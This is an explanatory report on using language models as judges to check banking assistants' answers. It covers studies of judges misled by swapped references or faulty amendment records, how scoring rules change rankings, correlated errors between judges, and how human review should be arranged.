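*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on questions from four public sets. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the candidate matched the reference. The researchers then swapped the reference for one that contradicted what the judge had learned. Some swaps were random, such as naming Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and others were wrong but plausible.

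After the reference answer is swapped, a judge can wrongly reject a candidate that matches the new reference or wrongly accept one that gives the original answer. The table shows how often four judges made each error on one question set.

| Judge | Rejected a match, random swap | Rejected a match, plausible swap | Accepted the original answer, random swap | Accepted the original answer, plausible swap |
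|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 29% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 2% | 26% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25% | 1% | 35% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 0.4% | 7% | 3% |

For a bank, the plausible swaps are the better guide, and accepting the original answer is the more dangerous error. An example would be a judge that marks "SR 11-7" correct when the answer key lists SR 26-2. Not all of these errors come from a conflict, because Qwen2.5 72B also accepted 17% of plausible wrong answers when the reference was the original one.

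Instructions helped GPT-4o only a little. Its accuracy on this question set fell by 13.0 points after plausible swaps, or by 11.2 points if the prompt instead told it to rely only on the reference. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the drop to 8.1 points, but increased the drop after random swaps from 37.3 to 40.3 points.

Lee and colleagues also found that judges followed the reference more closely on fast-changing facts than on long-standing ones, probably because the judges had learned less about the fast-changing facts. A judge should therefore grade answers about the savings rate more reliably than answers about SR 11-7. But the bank can avoid the problem in both cases by having ordinary software compare the rate or letter number with the answer key.

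### Forty-eight replaced internet standards

In November 2026 Shah and colleagues tested whether judges notice that an answer cites a replaced document. They took 48 replacements from the official index of Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that define internet standards. For each one, they wrote an answer that cited the old RFC after it had been replaced, along with matched correct answers to expose judges that simply reject old documents. The judge had to pass or flag each answer and give a reason. It saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new RFCs, but no sentence stating that one had replaced the other.

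Most runs added a line from an amendment record, which lists each replaced document, its replacement and the date of the change. When the line was correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught all 48 citations to replaced documents, and the open model Gemma 4 26B caught 47. A simple lookup in the same record would also catch all 48, without a language model.

To imitate the gaps in real records, the researchers removed half the links at random. For the 24 affected citations, the record listed the replaced RFC as "in force", although the judge could still read both abstracts. The table shows how many of the 24 each judge caught.

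| What the judge received besides the two texts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Faulty record, "in force" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Faulty record, "no replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Faulty record, labeled an unverified note | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| Faulty record, with a warning that it is incomplete | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

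All four judges did much better without the faulty record than with it. When the record listed the old RFC as "in force", they missed 77 citations in total, and in 75 of those cases they raised no objection at all. A second random draw, which shared half its links with the first, gave similar results. In that draw, removing the record reduced the number of missed citations from 22 to 4 for Gemini, 24 to 10 for GPT-5.5, 19 to 12 for Claude and 17 to 0 for Gemma.

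Although the entry "No replacement recorded" was literally true, the judges caught far fewer outdated citations with it than from the texts alone. If a bank's record omits the replacement of the OCC's Bulletin 2011-12, for example, a judge might pass an answer that cites it, even with the new bulletin in its input.

### Warnings bring back the false alarms

Telling the judges that the record was unverified or incomplete restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude. Claude had only eight catches to regain, so its improvement wasn't statistically significant. The change also brought back false alarms on RFCs that a newer document had partly updated but not replaced. The next table shows how many of 48 citations of such RFCs each judge wrongly flagged.

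| What the judge received besides the two texts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Faulty record, "in force" | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Faulty record, labeled an unverified note | 4 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Faulty record, with a warning that it is incomplete | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The record was right about all these documents, so a judge that weighed the record against the texts case by case would have had no reason to flag more documents after a warning. Shah and colleagues conclude that the three judges mostly switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts.

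The cause of the original drop is unclear. Trusting an official-looking record is reasonable when nothing suggests that it has gaps, but the judges may also have given too much weight to a short, explicit line. In a follow-up run, the researchers let the judges report conflicts between the record and the texts. Gemini reported a conflict for 14 of the 24 citations, so it could often detect one even though it had passed most of these answers without comment. GPT-5.5 reported two conflicts, Gemma three and Claude none.

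It is also uncertain how well these results apply to banks. The two draws cover only 36 different replacements, all from one collection of technical standards. The judges saw abstracts, while a bank's judge might have to read a 40-page policy. The researchers removed links at random, but a bank's record is more likely to lack recent changes or those from a particular issuer.

The judges also seem to have treated similarity between two documents as a sign that one had replaced the other. When given both texts but no record, they caught 29 to 33 of the 33 replacements with near-identical titles. When the titles differed, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of 15, Gemini caught 11, Claude caught 7 and Gemma caught 2. Every update they wrongly flagged had nearly the same title as the original. A judge might do well with rate sheets, since a new one usually looks like the old one. It might do worse when a policy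 with a new name replaces an old one, or when an amendment has the same title as the agreement it changes.

### Keeping the lookup and the judge apart

A bank that has a record of replacements should use ordinary software to check it. The study's counts also suggest having the judge compare the texts without seeing the record. An answer then needs attention if either the lookup or the judge flags it.

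In the experiment, the lookup would have caught the 24 replaced citations whose links were still in the record. The totals below add the replaced citations that each judge caught from the texts alone.

| Judge | Judge sees the faulty record | Lookup and judge work separately |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
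| Gemma 4 26B | 23 of 48 | 37 of 48 |

The drawback is the six to nine false alarms on updated documents. If the bank's record lists partial amendments as well as replacements, software can attach that information to the flag so that a reviewer can quickly dismiss a false alarm.

This arrangement works only if the judge receives the newer document. In a pilot, Gemini received only the answer and its citation. It objected to all 24 citations to replaced documents, but identified the replacement as the problem in only 11. If SR 26-2 is missing from both the record and the library, the bank is again relying on what the judge learned in training.

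### How the scoring rule changes the result

Using a second model as a judge can also change which assistant looks best. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, wrote 406 questions about Indian securities and banking rules, including 78 about the order of events or which version of a rule was in force. Twelve models answered each question with the relevant passage in the input. Pall scored the same answers by text matching, which compares words and numbers with the reference answer, and with a judge, the small Microsoft model phi4-mini. The judge was used for only 344 of the questions because the other 62 had yes-or-no answers.

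The twelve models scored between 75% and 90% under text matching and between 87% and 95% with the judge. Only one had the same rank under both methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from tenth place to first. A DeepSeek model was last under text matching and seventh with the judge, but it tied for first under a third rule, which counted an answer as correct if either method accepted it.

Neither method was clearly right. Pall reviewed 174 answers on which phi4-mini and another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, disagreed, and found phi4-mini right on 43% of them. In an earlier check of 28 of Gemini's verdicts, every time Gemini was wrong, it had credited an answer with sound working but a wrong conclusion. An outdated answer can look similar, since it may apply the old rule perfectly.

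The judge's instructions can also let an outdated answer pass. Pall allowed numbers within 1% of the reference, which is sensible for rounding. But if a bank cut a savings rate from 3.60% to 3.57%, the old rate would fall within that tolerance.

The study shows that a validator should fix the scoring rule before comparing models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose by almost 19 points when only the rule changed, which is more than the error limits of 0.1% to 10% in the earlier example. The study isn't evidence about knowledge conflicts, because it supplied the right passages and didn't test what the models already knew.

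### Testing the judge on known faults

Before relying on a judge, the bank should test it on answers that staff know to be right or wrong, because a judge that catches faulty answers may also flag correct ones. In the pilot by Shah and colleagues, Qwen2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 replaced citations but also flagged 43 of 48 citations that were correct on the date in the question. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced those false alarms to five.

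The bank should also remove some entries from its own record and see whether the judge still catches those faults. A test with a complete record would have made all four judges look almost perfect. The full RFC test takes about 1,200 model calls per judge, so a bank could run a similar test whenever a vendor updates the model.

Validation should count the judge's reasons as well as its verdicts. When given both texts but no record, Claude, Gemini and Gemma objected to about two in five answers that cited the new RFC, but never because they thought the RFC was out of date. Counting every objection as an error about dates would have made them look much worse at checking dates than they were.

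### Two judges may make the same mistake

Using judges from two vendors seems like a natural safeguard, but their errors may not be independent. If judges $A$ and $B$ miss shares $a$ and $b$ of the known faults, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$ab+\rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

Suppose two judges each miss 10% of 300 known faults. If their errors were independent, about 3 faults would be missed by both. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, about 18 would be missed by both, so the second judge would catch only about 12 of the 30 faults that the first one missed.

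That correlation comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which asked judges which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the design-effect formula, the three judges provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

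Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar problem when nine models from seven families classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The "right" label was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements.

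Choosing a second model from a different vendor may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports stronger correlations between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading judges from different developers (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading judge and a small open one was only 0.07. However, the small judges were much less accurate, and a panel of six leading judges and five small ones did no better on that test than the best three-model panel.

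None of these studies tested outdated documents, but judges with similar training cutoffs could easily share outdated facts. A bank should count how many known faults both judges miss before it treats their agreement as two pieces of evidence.

### Will stronger judges remove the problem?

Some evidence supports this view. In the reference-answer study, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points of accuracy after any swap, while GPT-4o lost up to 48.7. Newer judges' training data also covers more recent changes, perhaps including SR 26-2. Models newer than those in the RFC study may also handle faulty records better.

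A stronger judge model can't detect that a rate changed after its training ended unless the bank supplies the new rate sheet. A judge that reads documents well may still fail to use them. Gemini caught 23 of 24 replacements from the texts but missed 23 when the record had gaps. A capable judge might also accept a flawed record because it looks official, and the bank would need to improve the record to fix that.

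The remaining errors could also be harder to notice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges' errors stayed correlated even with each vendor's higher-tier model. GPT-5 made few errors after plausible swaps, but in most of them it accepted the original answer. It did so 3% of the time on one question set, far above the 0.1% limit for savings rates in the earlier example. Stronger judges will probably let fewer outdated answers through, but a bank should measure the reduction on its own documents before removing other checks.

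### What people should review

One bank in the Hong Kong trials used a model to decide whether information about a customer referred to the same person or company. The bank sent uncertain cases to compliance experts and used their decisions to improve the model. The HKMA also lists automatic referral of low-confidence answers among the banks' protections against misinformation.

Having reviewers check only the answers that the judge flags is useful for ambiguous cases but works poorly for outdated answers, which a model may give with complete confidence. When the judges in the RFC study missed a fault, they nearly always passed the answer without comment, so a reviewer who saw only flagged answers would not have seen it. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, plus extra answers about facts that changed recently.

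False alarms can take up much of reviewers' time. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 cite a replaced document and 495 correctly cite one that has been partly amended. At the rates GPT-5.5 achieved when given only the texts, the judge would flag about 96 of the 100 faulty answers and about 82 of the 495 correct ones. Even if the judge made no other mistakes, almost half its flags would be wrong. That is manageable when staff review a compliance assistant's answers later, but awkward when a public chatbot blocks every flagged reply.

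A person should check the source of any consequential answer, even if the lookup and the judge both pass it. Consequential answers include replies to complaints, advice on which rule applies and anything the bank will copy into a policy. The reviewer should read the source and its dates before seeing the judge's verdict, since a "pass" could make the reviewer less careful.

People make mistakes as well. Shah and colleagues also tried their method on Indian solar-power rules, using an answer key that AI had helped to build. Human reviewers reached a different outcome on 18 of 60 cases, and the researchers excluded that study from their main results. For disputed cases, a bank should have two people decide separately and a third settle any disagreement.

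The Hong Kong Monetary Authority also expects banks to let customers opt out of AI-generated decisions and ask for a person to intervene. This mainly helps customers who already doubt an answer.
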